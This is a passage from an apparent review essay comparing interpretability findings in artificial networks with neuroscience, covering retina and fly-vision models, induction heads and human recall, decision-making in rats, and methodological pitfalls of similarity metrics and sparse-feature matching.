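The researchers then compared the networks with 43 bipolar and amacrine cells from other retinas, which had not been used in training. They showed a flickering checkerboard to the cells and the networks, and looked for the unit whose response correlated best with each cell's. The best matches between cells and units were about as good as the best matches between recorded cells. Networks with different random starting weights gave similar results. The units that most resembled real cells also tended to reappear in networks fitted to other retinas.

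This study contains all three kinds of agreement. The researchers chose three layers because the retina has three stages at which cells pass on only signals above a threshold, so that resemblance is built in. The network was fitted to the ganglion cells' responses, and it predicts those of the bipolar and amacrine cells. The comparison with other recorded cells is useful because it gives the correlation to expect from two cells of the same type. But most of the 43 cells were OFF cells from earlier experiments, so they represent only part of the retina's variety. Any efficient code for natural images also has the basic properties of the network's units, such as a small central area with an opposing surround, so a network trained for another purpose might match the cells fairly well too.

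Resemblance between individual cells doesn't establish that the two circuits combine them in the same way. To find out how the networks combine them, the researchers calculated each unit's contribution to the output:

r = Σ A_c, where A_c = z_c · ∫₀¹ (∂r/∂z_c) dα

Here r is the ganglion cell's predicted firing rate and z_c is the filtered input to unit c. The integral averages the output's sensitivity to that unit as the stimulus rises from plain grey (α = 0) to full contrast (α = 1). If a ganglion cell computes max(0, z₁ − z₂) and the inputs are 3 and 1, the contributions are +3 and −1, which add up to its output of 2. Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues had introduced this approach for networks of the same kind in *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019). They kept only the units with large contributions and checked whether the smaller circuit still produced the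 response.

Both studies applied the method to a puzzling response. When a light flashes steadily, 6 to 12 times a second, and then skips a flash, ganglion cells fire a large burst. The longer the interval between flashes, the later the burst comes, so the retina must somehow retain the rhythm. The networks trained on photographs responded the same way, although their training included no regular flashes.

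Tanaka and colleagues traced the response to one OFF and two ON pathways. The first ON pathway adds up several recent flashes, so it contributes mainly when the flashes are close together, and it peaks early. The second responds only to the last flash and peaks later. As the flashes get further apart, the second pathway dominates and the burst comes later. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also found three pathways, with a changing balance between two of them setting the timing. But theirs were two OFF pathways and one ON, and the balance was between an OFF and an ON pathway rather than two ON pathways. The two teams share many members, and their networks had the same architecture.

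Each account may be accurate for the network it describes. If so, two networks can both predict ganglion cell responses well but use different mechanisms to time the burst, and at least one of those mechanisms differs from the salamander retina's. Earlier drug experiments suggested that the response needs ON bipolar cells, but both circuits contain an ON pathway, so that result doesn't distinguish them. Silencing particular types of bipolar cell might distinguish them. Tanaka and colleagues had proposed checking whether the reduced circuits stay the same across starting weights, architectures and recordings. The disagreement suggests that this check should come before any claim about the retina.

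Drug experiments were more useful for studying a second response, in which ganglion cells fire sooner when the change in brightness is stronger. Tanaka and colleagues attributed this to a fast OFF pathway that excites the cell and a slower ON pathway that cuts the excitation shorter as the stimulus gets stronger. However, when physiologists block the ON pathway in a real retina with drugs, the OFF pathway still responds sooner to stronger stimuli. The 2023 networks fit this result better, because both of their pathways carry excitation and inhibition, and each shows the effect by itself.

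The networks' abilities also depended on their training stimuli. Networks trained on photographs could not distinguish an object's motion from movement of the whole scene, although real ganglion cells can. They gained this ability after training on the retina's responses to films of swimming fish. A digital twin may therefore lack one of the animal's computations only because its training stimuli were too limited.

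### Motion vision in the fruit fly

Researchers now have a connectome for parts of the fruit fly's brain, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used this map to build a network of 45,669 model neurons of 64 types, with about 1.5 million connections that each correspond to a connection in the fly. Each connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, and chemical markers determine whether it excites or inhibits.

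The connectome does not show how quickly each neuron responds, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse. Neurons of the same type share these values, so only 734 numbers had to be learned. The researchers learned them by training networks to estimate motion in clips from the animated film *Sintel*, without using recordings of neural activity. They trained 50 networks from different starting values, focused on the ten that performed best, and compared the results with 26 published studies.

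The networks predicted correctly whether a cell type prefers light or dark for all 32 types where physiologists know the answer. They also predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons are the first to respond selectively to the direction of motion, T4 to bright edges and T5 to dark ones. The proposed mechanism for the T4 neurons that prefer upward motion is simple enough to follow:

1. Each T4 neuron receives fast excitation from the centre of its patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from just above it.
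2. A bright edge moving up reaches the centre first. The neuron fires before the inhibition arrives.
3. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first. By the time it reaches the centre, the inhibition has built up and cancels much of the excitation.

Recordings from flies show the same fast excitation and delayed, offset inhibition.

The match in preference for light or dark is less impressive than it sounds, because untrained networks with the full connectome but random values for the 734 numbers got it right too. This preference depends mainly on the number of inhibitory steps between a cell and the eye, which the researchers had built in. Direction selectivity required both the connectome and the training, so its agreement with the fly is a real prediction, although biologists already knew the answer.

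Even the two constraints together did not determine the mechanism. The 50 networks formed three groups according to how one subtype of T4 neuron behaved. It preferred upward motion in the first group, as in the fly, preferred downward motion in the second, and had no preference in the third. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the first two groups differed by less than half a percent. In the group with the reversed preference, two types of input neuron, Mi4 and Mi9, had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. Selecting the networks that matched the fly's measured T4 preference was enough to predict the Mi4 and Mi9 preferences correctly.

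The success may not carry over to densely connected circuits. In a simulation with small digit-recognition networks, Lappalainen and colleagues assumed they knew only which units were connected and learned the connection strengths by training on the task. When each unit had 10% of the possible connections, the correlation between true and predicted activity was 0.85, but at 80% it fell to 0.38. Adding noisy measurements of the connection strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 at any density.

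This work tests whether a task and a wiring diagram are enough to recover what individual cells do. It is not evidence of convergence, because the network's wiring was copied from the fly. A similar approach seems to work in mice. According to the review *Optimization in Visual Motion Estimation*, networks built with the mouse retina's connectivity and trained to judge the direction of moving dots developed units that resemble known direction-selective cells. Checking the models' untested predictions would be a stricter test. For example, Lappalainen and colleagues predict that a cell type called TmY3 detects motion separately from T4 and T5. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) uses the connectome, without any training, to predict that six other cell types in the fly respond to the orientation of shapes.

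### Induction heads and human recall

Language models have no counterpart to a fly's connectome, but interpretability researchers have worked out one of their mechanisms, the induction head, in unusual detail. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If a model reads "light cat table water … light cat", an induction head locates the earlier "cat" and makes "table", the word that followed it, more likely to come next. Researchers have found two ways that small two-layer networks can do this.

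In the first version, a head in layer one adds to each word's residual stream a record of the word before it, so the first "table" carries the information "preceded by cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", a head in layer two finds the position with that record and copies "table". In the second version, the layer-one head works on the second "cat". It finds the earlier "cat" and retrieves its position in the sequence, which is two. The layer-two head then attends to the next position, three, and copies "table".

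Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compared induction heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, a well-known account of how people recall lists. After studying a list, people may repeat the words in any order, but they tend to follow one word with another that was near it in the list, and more often with a later word than an earlier one. CMR explains this with a context that changes gradually, a fading blend of recent words:

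new context = ρ × old context + β × contribution of the current word

A large β makes older words fade faster, and ρ keeps the overall strength constant. The model stores each word together with the context just before it. If the list is "light, cat, table, water", it stores "table" with a context where "cat" is strong, and "water" with a context where "cat" is weaker.

Suppose a person has just recalled "cat". In CMR, this brings back the word's own trace, which is present only in the contexts of later words, and the context stored with the word, which resembles the contexts of its neighbours on both sides. If β is 0.7, the two count equally, and nothing remains from earlier recalls, the match is 0.71 for "table", 0.50 for "water" and 0.36 for "light". "Table" is the most likely next word, but the person may skip ahead to "water" or go back to "light".

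Ji-An and colleagues show that CMR can be rewritten as a network with two attention layers of the second kind. Looking up the context stored with "cat" corresponds to finding the earlier "cat" and its position, and using that context to find "table" corresponds to the copying step. The algebra is correct but not very specific, because any memory that stores pairs of items by adding them to one table can be written as a simplified form of attention, whether or not it resembles human memory. CMR also updates its context one word at a time, which an attention layer does not do.

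The comparison with real language models is between responses. For each head, the researchers measured how much attention it paid to words at different distances from the earlier occurrence, then adjusted four parameters of CMR to reproduce the curve. Across 12 models, the average squared error for the 20 strongest induction heads was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of parameters. This agreement results from fitting, and a bell curve is a weak baseline. The best-fitting values of β fell in a range similar to that for human recall, although the fitting did not aim for this. But one cannot tell from the curve which of the two induction mechanisms a head uses, and CMR also closely fits some heads that are not induction heads.

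To test whether these heads matter, the researchers ablated the 10% that best fitted CMR and measured how much a model's predictions improved between the 50th and the 500th word or word fragment of a text. In most models, this reduced the improvement more than ablating the same number of random heads did. However, the CMR-like heads include many induction heads, which other researchers already believed help models use earlier text, so the human-like spread of attention may contribute nothing. Comparing the effects of ablating induction heads that fit CMR well and ablating those that fit it poorly would separate the two explanations. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot isolate the role of the memory-like features, and that other heads may compensate for the ones removed.

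CMR is a model of behaviour that reproduces the order in which people recall words, so there was nothing to ablate on the human side. Its link to particular parts of the hippocampus is a proposal. Language models are also trained to predict the next word, so a preference for moving forward through a sequence needs no special explanation. The study gives a reason to look for a similar two-step lookup in the hippocampus, but it does not confirm that induction heads have a biological counterpart.

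### Flexible decisions and the choice of brain

Comparisons like these assume that there is one brain mechanism to match, but work on flexible decisions casts doubt on that. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained monkeys to judge either the direction or the colour of moving dots, with a cue showing which to judge. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex carried information about both properties, contrary to an obvious theory that the brain filters out the irrelevant one before it reaches the frontal areas involved in the decision.

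The researchers trained a recurrent network on the same task without fitting it to the recordings, and its overall activity followed paths similar to those in the recordings. They could then examine how the network ignored the irrelevant property. Let b be the direction in which a piece of evidence pushes the activity, and let s be the direction that determines how much of the push affects the decision. The evidence's eventual effect on the decision is s·b. In the network, b stayed much the same in both contexts while s changed. The researchers proposed that the monkeys' brains work the same way.

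The trouble is that changing b could achieve the same result. Suppose b = (1, 0) and s = (1, 0) when the evidence is relevant, so s·b = 1. To ignore the evidence, a network could change s to (0, 1) or change b to (0, 1), and in either case s·b becomes 0. More generally, the difference between two contexts is

Δ(s·b) = s̄·Δb + b̄·Δs

where the bars mark averages over the contexts. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2025), a team that included Mante and Sussillo, divided the first term again. A change in b along the direction that stores the accumulating decision takes effect at once. Other changes in b, and changes in s, take effect only as the activity develops. Under their assumptions, any network that performs the task must use some mixture of these three mechanisms. They found that existing recordings were compatible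 with every possible mixture, so the similarity between the monkeys and the 2013 network had not identified the monkeys' mechanism.

They then trained many rats on a version of the task with sound pulses that varied in pitch and came from the left or right. A cue told the rats whether to judge the pitch or the side. All the rats learned the task well, but their brains used different mixtures of mechanisms. The theory predicts that rats whose brains separate relevant from irrelevant evidence quickly will also show this quick separation in their behaviour, even for pulses just before the choice. Neural recordings and behaviour agreed with this prediction across individual rats.

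If rats of the same species solve a task by different mechanisms, a network that fails to match one rat may still match another, so a failed match is weaker evidence against an interpretability finding. A match is also weaker evidence for a finding, because researchers who can choose among several rats are more likely to find a resemblance by chance. Researchers could compare the difference between the network and an animal with the differences among animals, much as Maheswaranathan and colleagues did for cells in the retina. It would be better still to identify the network's mixture of mechanisms first, then predict how a rat with the same mixture should behave.

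### Testing for a shared algorithm

All these comparisons require someone to work out the mechanism on at least one side. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to identify the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its performance on the task, so each variant should still use the original algorithm. They then check whether a network's internal activity is closer to that of its own variant or to that of the other network. The score is 1 if neither is closer on average and 0 if the network's own variant is always closer.

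The researchers first tried this on networks they had programmed by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some networks sorted the list, while others counted duplicates. The average score was 0.43 between networks with different sorting methods but only 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. They then tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models and the Pythia family use different circuits for this. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

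Applying the test to an animal would require many harmless alterations to its brain, which is not feasible today. Recordings from several animals could perhaps replace the altered brains, but only if the animals used the same mechanism, and Pagan and colleagues' rats did not. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggests giving both animals and networks tasks that leave less room for variation, such as puzzles and games with clear rules. This would help most if the task were hard enough to rule out most alternative algorithms, as the contravariance principle requires, and the rats' task evidently was not hard enough to do so.

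## Comparing whole populations, and why a high score does not confirm a feature

In most comparisons between networks and brains, researchers show both systems the same images or sentences, record as many units and cells as they can, and calculate one score for how similar the two sets of activity are. These comparisons do not try to identify a mechanism. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) surveys this approach. The scores are often high, but a high score does not confirm the features that interpretability researchers find in the same networks.

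### Encoding models

An encoding model is a regression that predicts a brain response from a network's activity. Let xᵢ be the activations that image i produces in one layer, and yᵢ the response of one nerve cell or voxel to the same image. The researcher looks for weights w that bring w·xᵢ close to yᵢ. If the layer has more units than the experiment has images, ordinary regression can reproduce almost any set of responses, including noise. Ridge regression limits this by minimising

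Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to images that were not used to fit the weights.

Even a perfect model should fall short of a correlation of 1 with a cell's measured responses, because the cell responds a little differently each time the animal sees the same image. If two independent measurements of the cell's responses correlate at ρ, a model that exactly predicted the cell's true average responses would correlate with one measurement at only √ρ, a limit called the noise ceiling. For example, if ρ is 0.49, the ceiling is 0.7. A model with a correlation of 0.56 reaches 80% of that ceiling and explains 64% of the variance that a perfect model would, but only 31% of the total variance in the measurement.

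### Distances between responses

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) requires no fitted weights. For every pair of images, the researcher calculates how far apart the two patterns of activity are:

D_ij = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The score is the correlation between the network's table of these distances and the brain's. Researchers don't have to pair units with cells, so they can compare a layer of 5,000 units with 200 recorded neurons.

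Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is similar but uses products instead of distances. After subtracting each unit's average over all the images, the researcher calculates K_ij = xᵢ·xⱼ for the network and L_ij = yᵢ·yⱼ for the brain. The linear version of the score is

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

It equals 1 if the two tables are proportional.

### From 2014 to the present

Yamins and colleagues made encoding models prominent in 2014. They searched for networks that recognised objects well, then used them to predict recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. The best network's top layer explained about half of the explainable variance in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of object vision, although the network was not trained on neural data. Networks that recognised objects better also predicted the cells' responses better.

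In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of people reading or listening to language. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to predict brain responses better, and the best models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance. That percentage is relative to the noise ceiling, which is often low for language. If the ceiling is a correlation of 0.3, a model that explains all the explainable variance still leaves 91% of the raw variance unexplained.

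Researchers have since reported good predictions for hearing, touch, movement and navigation. High scores are now common enough that researchers mainly disagree about what they mean. Yamins and Nayebi add that early layers tend to match early brain areas and late layers late ones, which would be surprising if the networks succeeded only because they have so many units to combine. But even untrained networks often predict brain responses better than chance, and different measures rank networks differently. In a comparison of many networks by Soni and colleagues, cited by Yamins and Nayebi, encoding scores correlated at 0.73 with RSA scores and 0.67 with CKA scores, and RSA and CKA scores correlated at only 0.64 with each other.

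### Rotating the activity

Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to curves and one that responds to texture. A second layer has the same activity rotated by 45°, with a constant added to one unit to keep its values from being negative.

| Image | Curve unit | Texture unit | Rotated unit 1 | Rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve only | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Texture only | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
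| Both | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

Neither rotated unit detects curves. The first responds equally to a curve and to texture. The second responds most to texture, less to a blank image, and least to a curve. Yet the distances between images are the same in both layers. For example, the curve and texture images are 2.83 apart, and the curve and blank images are 2 apart. Both layers therefore have the same RSA score with any brain.

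This holds for any number of units. A rotation is a matrix Q for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix, so for any constant c,

‖(Qxᵢ + c) − (Qxⱼ + c)‖² = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀQᵀQ(xᵢ − xⱼ) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

CKA doesn't change either, because a rotation preserves the products xᵢ·xⱼ and subtracting the averages removes the constant. Ridge regression's predictions also stay the same. If weights w predict a cell from the original layer, weights Qw give the same predictions from the rotated one, since (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x, and the penalty is the same because Qw and w have the same length. In the example, subtracting rotated unit 2 from rotated unit 1, dividing by √2 and adding 1 gives back the curve unit's responses exactly. An encoding model would therefore predict a curve-detecting neuron equally well from the original layer, which has a curve detector, and from the rotated layer, which doesn't.

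Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance* that most popular similarity measures are unaffected by rotations. One common form of RSA is a partial exception because it compares patterns by correlation instead of distance. Computing the correlation involves subtracting each pattern's average across units, and a rotation can change that average. But in any layer with more than two units, many rotations do not change it.

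A researcher's claim that a particular unit detects curves would be true of the first layer and false of the second, but the score is equally probable either way, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

### Directions and small features

The rotated layer still has a curve direction, even though no single unit lies along it, so this objection does not rule out a claim about directions. Another objection to such a claim is that a score for a whole population depends mostly on whatever varies most. If a feature accounts for 0.1% of a layer's variance, removing it changes the squared distances between images by only 0.1% on average, and the score will hardly move.

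*Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2024) reduced each network to the ten dimensions it shared most with other networks, and then to five. The RSA scores with the human visual cortex barely fell, and for trained networks they even rose slightly. Every feature outside those few dimensions could therefore have been an artifact without changing the score much. *Representation Biases* adds that networks represent some features much more strongly than others because of factors such as complexity or frequency in the training data. Large language models, for instance, represent many nonlinear features weakly, while linear ones dominate their activity. A feature can therefore matter to the network's task and still have little effect on the score.

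Encoding models can find meaningful directions in a network's feature space, but these are better evidence about the brain than about the network. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* used features from an image network to predict responses recorded in people. In the fusiform gyrus, a region involved in recognising faces and objects, 41% of visually responsive recording channels on the left and 44% on the right had responses that varied along a direction in the network's feature space. For one channel, this direction ran from natural to artificial objects. The regression chose the direction to fit that channel's responses, so the result is informative about the channel but does not show that the network itself represents naturalness as a feature.

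### Can a linear match rule out a rotation?

The theorems by Yamins and Nayebi may get around the rotation argument. Under their conditions, a linear match in two successive layers, with the "zero if negative" rule applied between them, implies a unit-by-unit match, which rules out a rotation.

Some evidence from networks fits this. Thobani and colleagues trained similar image classifiers from different random starting weights. In each layer, a linear map could nearly match one network's activity to another's before the rule was applied. The match was worse afterwards, then recovered at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi take this drop as a sign that the networks really use the rule.

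For imperfect matches, they prove that the fraction of units that match is at least

m/d − (combined error in the two layers)²/(κ²d)

Here d is the number of units in the layer, m is the number the task needs, and κ is a constant that depends on the set of networks and on how close a match the researcher requires. Nobody has calculated κ for a standard architecture. If κ is small, even a modest error makes the bound negative, and a negative bound guarantees nothing. Errors in comparisons with brains are usually large, so published scores do not yet rule out a rotation. In language models, the theorem applies to some parts of each layer but not to the residual stream, where a linear match gives no information about individual coordinates.

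Yamins and Nayebi also show that a low RSA score doesn't refute a feature. Suppose one network has a single curve unit and another has nine identical copies of it. An encoding model can give each copy a ninth of the weight, but in RSA the copies triple the distance between a curve and a blank image without changing the distance between a texture and a blank image. Electrodes that happen to pick up many cells of one kind have the same effect. Yamins and Nayebi suggest removing such redundancy before comparing the tables.

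### Dimensions that many networks share

A single score for a whole layer does not show which parts of the layer match the brain. Chen and Bonner therefore gave each dimension its own scores. Their dimensions were principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them. They examined more than 200,000 dimensions from trained networks, including 20 copies of one network with different starting weights, 19 networks with different architectures, and nine trained on different tasks.

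They measured each dimension's universality, meaning how well ridge regression could predict it from the other networks in the same set. To measure its similarity to the brain, they predicted the same dimension from the fMRI responses of eight people who had all seen the same 872 photographs. Most dimensions scored near zero on both measures. A small group scored high on both, and hardly any scored high only on similarity to the brain. The shared dimensions captured more than simple image statistics. In a late layer, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped pictures of people, animals, food and sports, and their arrangement of the images correlated at 0.35 with the meanings of captions, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal.

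Chen and Bonner decomposed only the networks and left the brain data as voxels, so the match could not have come from applying the same decomposition to both. But principal components favour high-variance directions, which are easier to predict from anything. Components with higher variance did tend to be more universal, although some of the top ten had low scores. Chen and Bonner scored every dimension and averaged over people, so they did not have to search for lucky pairs. The pattern was the same when they replaced the regression with a single best-matching predictor, chosen on one part of the images and tested on another.

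The results support the claim that a small shared space recurs, but they don't show that particular features within it recur, because any rotation of the ten most universal dimensions would span the same space.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for dimensions that people could interpret. They showed 22,248 pictures of objects to 162 image networks. For each network, they calculated a table S of similarities between images and approximated it as

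S ≈ WWᵀ, with no negative entries in W

W has 50 columns, and each column is a dimension that assigns every image a weight of zero or more. Banning negative weights mostly determines the columns, because rotating them would usually make some weights negative. The researchers then matched the 50 dimensions of each network one to one with those of every other network and averaged the squared cosine between matched dimensions.

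Two unrelated lists of positive numbers always overlap somewhat, so the researchers corrected the scores for the overlap that remained after shuffling the images. The corrected scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Two runs of the same method on one network typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions were far from identical across networks. The one-to-one pairing and the shuffling deal well with chance matches. The method itself is also unlikely to have produced the shared dimensions, since noise and raw pixels scored close to zero.

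Human raters judged 78% of the least universal dimensions uninterpretable, but only 4% of the most universal. Interpretable features may therefore be more likely to recur across networks. But the model-specific dimensions contributed as much to their networks' similarity tables as the universal ones did. A component can account for much of a network's activity and still have no counterpart elsewhere, so failing to find a counterpart in a brain is weak evidence that the component is an artifact.

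Mahner and colleagues report that neither architecture, training objective nor training data explains universality. Network accuracy and size did not predict universality either, with correlations of −0.04 and 0.08. The claim about training objective is too strong. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, the kind of task explained an estimated 60% of the variance in universality, with object and scene classification at the top. All 23 scored well below the typical network in the study. Some of the other comparisons were too small to detect anything but large effects. One compared nine networks trained with three objectives, and the objective explained an estimated 38% of the variance without reaching significance. It is safer to conclude that many different designs produce universal dimensions and that no single design choice accounts for them.

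Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted activity in macaque IT better (r = 0.74). Some of this correlation could come from the networks trained on narrow tasks, if they also predict IT poorly. Comparing dimensions within each network avoids this problem. The more universal half of a network's dimensions predicted activity in the monkeys' cells better than the other half did. The more universal half also predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing. As Mahner and colleagues acknowledge, their networks were mostly built for tasks people find useful, so "universal" means shared within that group.

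These studies find that more universal representations are also more similar to the brain's. In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024) varied universality by choosing sets of sentences and images on which networks agreed strongly or weakly about which items were similar. They then compared the networks with brains on each set and found greater similarity on the sets where the networks agreed strongly.

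Hosseini and colleagues selected the stimuli using networks alone, so noise in the brain data could not have influenced the selection. The selection could still have favoured sets with one obvious contrast, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, that almost any system would reflect. The researchers did examine which properties distinguished the sets. Matching the sets on those properties and repeating the comparison would show how much of the result comes from a general tendency to converge and how much from a few easy contrasts.

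### Matching units one to one

To test whether individual units matter, researchers need a measure that changes when the activity rotates. Khosla and Williams start from the Procrustes distance, which rotates one population to fit the other as closely as possible:

min over rotations Q of ‖X − YQ‖

X and Y contain the responses of the two populations, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. If Q can only reorder the units, the measure pairs each unit in one population with a unit in the other. The curve and texture units would then match another curve and texture pair perfectly, but they would not perfectly match rotated versions of themselves.

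Brains and networks rarely have the same number of units, so Khosla and Williams allow each unit to divide its share among several partners. All the units in a population must receive equal shares in total. With P_ij as the share linking unit i to unit j, the score is

max over P of Σ P_ij · corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The equal shares prevent a large population from matching everything. Suppose networks X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, and network Z contains copies of all six. If each unit in X and Y is matched to its best partner in Z, both networks match Z perfectly, because the other half of Z is ignored each time. With equal shares, X and Y each score only 0.5 with Z. Khosla and Williams report that the tuning of single units agrees above chance in deep layers of networks and in brains.

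In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) applied tests of this kind to several brain systems and to networks trained on natural images or sounds. The axes agreed between individuals, between networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. This is direct evidence against the idea that only the overall geometry matters. The axes also had practical advantages, such as requiring fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages.

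These tests compare units as they are, so no decomposition can have created the match. Searching for the best pairing raises the score, but researchers can rotate one population at random, repeat the search and see how far the score falls. The rotated population has the same geometry and number of candidates, so the drop in score must come from the change of axes.

The meaning of an axis is less clear in fMRI data. Because a voxel combines many neurons, agreement between voxels and units partly reflects which neurons lie next to each other. For instance, faces activate their own patch of cortex, so some voxels would be selective for faces even if each neuron in them also responded to other things. The score is also an average over all pairs. To support a claim about one feature, researchers would have to identify its partner using some of the images and check that the two still agree on others.

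### One method for networks and brains

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used the same procedure on networks and brains to look for features that no single unit represents. They started with an image classifier and used K-means clustering to group images that produced similar patterns of activity. The centre of each group defines a direction. They then took the five images that most activated each unit or direction, and gave it a higher interpretability score the more similar those images were to one another. An image network calculated the similarities, and its results agreed moderately well with people's judgments for units in early layers.

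The directions scored higher than the units. Klindt and colleagues found the same in recordings from 449 sites in macaque IT, 159 neurons in a macaque face area, and human fMRI voxels. They suggest that brains, like networks, may store more features than they have neurons.

Here the shared method could easily have produced the agreement. K-means groups images that the whole population responds to similarly, so the images closest to a group's centre should tend to resemble one another. The top images for a single unit only have to produce a high response in that unit. Directions should therefore score higher than units in almost any system that responds similarly to similar images, whether or not it stores extra features. Klindt and colleagues found the gap in untrained networks too, so it can't be good evidence for features that training produces.

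They also found that directions carried over from one person to another better than voxels did. To transfer a group, they kept its images and calculated a new centre from the second person's responses. The new direction therefore uses information about which images belong together, which a single voxel lacks. A direction also averages over many voxels, which reduces noise. A fairer baseline would use the same method to transfer groups of images chosen at random or by colour.

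The study doesn't match particular network features with particular brain features, so it didn't need to correct for a large search over pairs. It is also compatible with the evidence for privileged axes, because single neurons may be more consistent than randomly rotated directions without being the most interpretable directions.

### Sparse features and voxels

Sparse decomposition came to interpretability from neuroscience. In 1996, Olshausen and Field looked for a way to describe small patches of photographs with only a few active elements at a time, and the elements they found resembled simple cells in the visual cortex. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes this work as one of the foundations of computational neuroscience. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes that neurons, originally the sparse elements that explained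 the images, are in interpretability the data that sparse features explain.

A sparse decomposition of photographs can produce brain-like elements without any trained network. So if researchers apply sparse decomposition to both a network's activity and a brain's responses to the same photographs, the results may agree because both reflect the photographs. Decomposing the photographs directly would show how much agreement to expect from the photographs alone.

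A network trained on one task can model all three main streams of the higher visual cortex surprisingly well, although neuroscientists associate the streams with different functions. To investigate this, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025), in *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, applied a sparse decomposition to the brain's responses. It revealed clearly different components in the three streams. A measure based on such components also showed that standard image networks were closer to the ventral stream, which supports object recognition, than to the other two. The shared photographs cannot easily explain that difference, because they were the same for all three streams.

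Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, made the most direct attempt to match sparse features with brain responses. They trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of six image networks, with 16 times as many features as the layer had dimensions. They compared each feature's responses to photographs with those of each voxel in eight people, and matched each voxel to the most similar feature. The highest similarity was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match, and each person's average across voxels was between 0.20 and 0.29.

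Only the networks went through the autoencoder, so the method did not impose the same structure on both sides. The number of candidates is a bigger concern. One network has 12 layers of 768 dimensions, which the autoencoder turned into 147,456 features, any of which could be matched to a given voxel. With 9,000 photographs, a random feature would typically correlate with a voxel at about ±0.01, and the best of 147,456 would reach roughly 0.05. The matches for this network averaged between 0.19 and 0.28, so noise cannot explain them. The maximum of 0.76 is less informative because it is the best result over all voxels, features, layers and networks.

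Random noise is an easy baseline to beat, though, because real candidates all respond to the content of the photographs. Many voxels respond more when a picture contains people, and a large enough set of directions will probably include one that does the same, whether or not the autoencoder has found a component that the network uses. Mao and colleagues also compared the features before applying the "zero if negative" step that makes them sparse. At that point, each feature is a weighted sum of the layer's activity, so choosing the best one amounts to fitting an encoding model with 12,288 possible sets of weights per layer. Their main analysis does not control for this choice. An obvious control would be to draw 12,288 random directions in the same layer and measure how well the best of them matches each voxel.

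They do report that features matched to face, body, place, word and food areas responded to the corresponding things in other sets of images. This is a useful check, but they chose those features for their resemblance to the areas, so some agreement was likely. They also compared the matched features with the weights of encoding models, which they treated as the truth about each voxel, and found average correlations between 0.19 and 0.50 for the six networks. This second check is partly circular, because they had fitted the encoding models to the same networks.

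The matches would be much more convincing if researchers chose each voxel's feature using half of the photographs and reported the similarity on the other half, as Chen and Bonner did for their single best predictors. Many sparse features do not reappear when an autoencoder is trained again from different starting weights, so researchers could then retrain it and check whether each voxel gets a feature with the same meaning. A feature that passed both tests and clearly outperformed the random directions would be a good candidate for ablation in the network.

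## What untrained networks, noise and simple baselines also produce

A feature in a trained network may closely match a brain response for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. Researchers can test this by running the same analysis, with the same inputs, on a network that has the same architecture but still has the random weights from which training starts. If a brain-like motif is just as common in the untrained network, its match with a brain cannot be evidence of a learned computation, because the match was equally likely without learning.

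A motif in an untrained network may come from the architecture. A convolutional network, for instance, applies each filter at every position in an image, so its units tolerate some shifts whatever their weights. The motif may also appear because the inputs differ so plainly that almost any set of filters separates them, or because the selection test is so lenient that many units pass. A motif that comes from the architecture is still present in the network, but one that depends on a lenient test is a method artifact.

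### Number-selective units

Newborns and many animals can estimate how many items they see without counting. Monkeys have neurons that respond most to a particular number of items, and respond less as the number gets further from it. *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) reported similar units in a convolutional network trained only to classify objects in photographs.

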